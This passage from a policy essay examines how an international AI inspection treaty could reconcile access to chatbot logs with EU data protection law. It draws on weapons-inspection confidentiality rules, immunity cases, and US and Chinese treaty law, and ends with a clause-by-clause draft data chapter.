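The Belgian case also shows a risk of sending records through a national authority. This route means a developer does not have to judge a foreign request, but a regulator can still order the authority to stop. If an inspection programme depended on one Irish office, a single complaint from a chatbot user could lead to the programme being suspended.

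### Secrets of states and companies

Weapons inspectors have handled confidential information for decades, so their rules are an obvious starting point for an AI Inspectorate. Those rules are strict, but their drafters were thinking about factories and governments.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) works under a confidentiality annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its staff may request only the minimum information they need, and each signs a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it. Information counts as confidential if the state it concerns says so, or if the director-general thinks that disclosing it could damage that state or the working of the convention, but damage to a private person is not a listed ground.

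If information leaks, the director-general can discipline the employee responsible and waive their immunity. A special commission hears disputes between a member state and the organisation over leaks. Individuals cannot bring cases there, and the annex states that the organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff. A chemical company could ask its government to complain, but a chatbot user whose own government ran the inspection would have nobody to ask.

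The annex also requires the organisation to share some information routinely with all its members, including their declarations, so that each can judge whether the others comply. This makes sense for information about chemical stocks. But if the information included people's conversations, sharing it with a member that has no EU agreement would violate the Court's condition on onward disclosure.

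Under its standard safeguards agreement, the International Atomic Energy Agency must take every precaution to protect "commercial and industrial secrets" and other confidential information. It may give specific details to its governing board and to staff who need them, but in general may not publish them or pass them to other states. A state can ask the agency to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises, without sending it to the agency's headquarters in Vienna. Inspectors can therefore already review a reactor's design without taking a copy.

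An AI Inspectorate could copy these rules for Class 1 and Class 2 records and for model code, where most of the secrets belong to companies and states. For conversations, it would need a second set of rules giving the people in them the right to find out that someone had read their words, to complain, and to receive compensation. The data protection principles that the United Nations adopted in 2018 for its own agencies reflect some of these concerns, but give no one a right to enforce them in court.

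### Immunity and the gap in redress

Suppose an employee of the Inspectorate sells a politician's conversations to a newspaper. The politician probably could not sue the Inspectorate, because states normally give international organisations immunity so that no member can use its own courts to control them. National courts and regulators usually cannot demand these organisations' files either, so Ireland's data protection authority could not demand to see the logs of who had opened the chats. Suing the developer would not help much if it had lawfully disclosed the records under the treaty.

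Haiti shows how wide the gap can be. In 2010 United Nations peacekeepers brought cholera to the country, starting an epidemic that killed about 10,000 people. Victims sued in New York, but a federal appeals court held in 2016 that the UN was immune, even though it had not offered them the alternative procedure its own rules called for.

In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights held that an important factor in accepting an international organisation's immunity was whether people had a reasonable alternative way to protect their rights. It later held that immunity can stand even without one, in a case brought by relatives of people killed at Srebrenica who had tried to sue the United Nations in the Netherlands. But a court that upholds an organisation's immunity can still find that the EU should not have sent it data, because the EU Charter of Fundamental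 Rights requires an effective remedy before a tribunal. The European Patent Organisation satisfied the Commission on this point by accepting binding arbitration.

Using a team of national officials does not avoid the problem, because foreign states also have immunity. In the agreement on bank data, the United States partly addressed this by letting Europeans use its courts. An American court might hear a complaint against the US member of an AI inspection team, but an Irish user would be unlikely to win a case in Beijing over what a Chinese official had done with her chats.

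### Treaties in American and Chinese law

A treaty that two-thirds of the US Senate approves has the same rank as a federal statute, and the later of the two prevails if they conflict. A later treaty could therefore, in principle, override the Stored Communications Act. But American courts apply a treaty directly only if it is "self-executing", meaning it takes effect without further legislation. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to enforce a treaty commitment because Congress had not passed a law to carry it out. An agreement that the president makes alone would satisfy the exemption in the Justice Department's data rule, but it could not override a statute. Developers would want an act of Congress before they allowed inspection of their logs.

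Neither a treaty nor a statute can override the US Constitution, including the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it required the government to obtain a warrant if a site's owner refused an inspection. The Senate had also approved the convention on the condition that no chemical samples taken in the United States would leave the country for analysis, and it might well demand that prompts collected under an AI treaty stay in the country too.

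China's constitution has no rule on how treaties rank against ordinary laws. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress must ratify any treaty that departs from Chinese legislation, and it could approve one that replaced the usual data export procedures. However, the Foreign Relations Law of 2023 provides that carrying out a treaty must not harm China's sovereignty, national security or public interests. Officials could cite this provision to refuse a particular inspection. A treaty should therefore name the Chinese authority that approves disclosures and give it a deadline, because a general promise of access would leave the decision open for each inspection.

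### Could rival states meet European standards?

The EU can approve a single authority without approving its country's whole legal system. The Canadian agreement treats one authority as adequate if it follows the agreement, and the arrangement for bank data does the same for the US Treasury. Opinion 1/15 allows another country to protect data by different means from Europe's if they are equally effective in practice. A small Chinese or American inspection office with its own premises, outside overseers and a short list of permitted uses might therefore pass a test that its government as a whole would fail.

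They can also argue that the United States has already changed its rules to suit Europe. The Commission concluded that American authorities had limited intelligence agencies' access to Europeans' data and set up an independent redress system, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *First review of EU-US Data Privacy Framework*. The EU's General Court upheld the Commission's decision on the framework in September 2025.

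Sceptics reply that a special office still has to obey its country's law. The CJEU struck down two earlier arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because American surveillance law overrode the promises companies had made. The present American safeguards depend on an executive order, which a president can withdraw. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and a Chinese inspector could hardly refuse by citing the treaty. Nor could a foreign user reasonably expect a Chinese court to rule against the security services.

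The sceptics are right about China if the plan is to give its officials readable conversations. The United States could probably qualify if the conversations went to a closely supervised agency, though a future court might disagree. The optimists' case is much stronger if conversations stay in Ireland and foreign officials receive only results, because those officials would then hold no personal data that their own governments' laws could reach. Rival states would have to decide whether to trust such results, which depends more on the machines and their overseers than on privacy law.

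### A data chapter, clause by clause

The table sketches the data chapter of an AI inspection treaty to which the EU is a party. The right-hand column gives the rule behind each clause.

| Clause | What it would provide | Why the treaty needs it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Inspectors may use records only to check the treaty's limits on training and use | The Charter and Article 5 of the GDPR require a specified purpose |
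| 2. Records | An annex lists every type of record, the largest permitted sample and the period it covers, with no "etc." | Opinion 1/15 rejected vague headings |
| 3. Duty to disclose | Each state must pass a law that obliges companies to supply the listed records | Articles 6 and 9 of the GDPR need a legal basis; US courts may not apply a treaty directly |
| 4. Keeping logs | Companies keep only a small sample, chosen blind, for a fixed number of days | The CJEU does not allow general and indiscriminate retention of communications data |
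| 5. Conversations | Text stays in the country of inspection; a program checks it and releases only results | Opinion 1/15 barred the transfer of sensitive data |
| 6. Reading | A court or independent body must approve any request to read individual conversations, except in an emergency | Opinion 1/15 on later use; the Fourth Amendment |
| 7. Automated flags | A person reviews every flag before anyone acts on it | Opinion 1/15 on automated analysis |
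| 8. Deletion | Inspectors delete a sample when the check is complete, and keep disputed records for at most five years | Opinion 1/15 on retention |
| 9. Onward disclosure | No government receives personal data from the Inspectorate without an equivalent EU agreement or an adequacy decision | Opinion 1/15; Article 44 of the GDPR |
| 10. Notice | The developer tells users if a person has read their conversations, once this can no longer harm the inspection | Opinion 1/15; Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR |
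| 11. Oversight | Independent overseers see every search and can block it | Article 8(3) of the Charter requires independent supervision |
| 12. Redress | Anyone may take a complaint to binding arbitration, and the Inspectorate may not plead immunity against an award | Article 47 of the Charter |
| 13. Permissions | Before the first visit, each state issues every exemption, licence and approval that its law requires | The Stored Communications Act; the US rule on bulk data; Articles 36 and 41 of the Chinese data laws |
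| 14. Withdrawal | A state that leaves must go on protecting any data it has received | The Canadian agreement has the same rule |

Clause 10 makes the developer responsible for notifying users because inspectors see only coded conversations and do not know whom to notify. Requiring them to find out would expose the people the clause is meant to protect. Clause 11 borrows from the agreement on bank data. It goes further than the Charter requires, since a supervisor can be independent without watching every search, but rival states would probably want live oversight anyway.

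Clauses 5 and 9 would cause the most argument. A state that suspects a rival of cheating will want its own experts to read the suspicious conversations, but clause 5 would let them do so only in Ireland, with approval under clause 6. Even then, showing a conversation to a foreign official is probably a transfer. The drafters could therefore let only Irish officials or other readers from the EU see the text, or admit officials from states that meet the EU's standard and accept that some members would see more than others. The first option treats the foreign members alike and is easier to defend before the CJEU.

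Clause 14 relies on a state that has left the treaty to keep its promise to delete files. Such a state is unlikely to delete useful ones, which is another reason not to let it hold the files in the first place.

Before the EU is bound by the treaty, a member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission can ask the CJEU for an opinion on the whole chapter. If the opinion is negative, the agreement cannot enter into force until the parties change it or the EU changes its founding treaties. The request about the Canadian agreement was made in 2015 and answered in July 2017. Negotiators who want inspections to start on time should seek an opinion as soon as the text is settled, because a ruling against the treaty after the first visits would make the other states doubt that the EU had ever meant to open its data centres.
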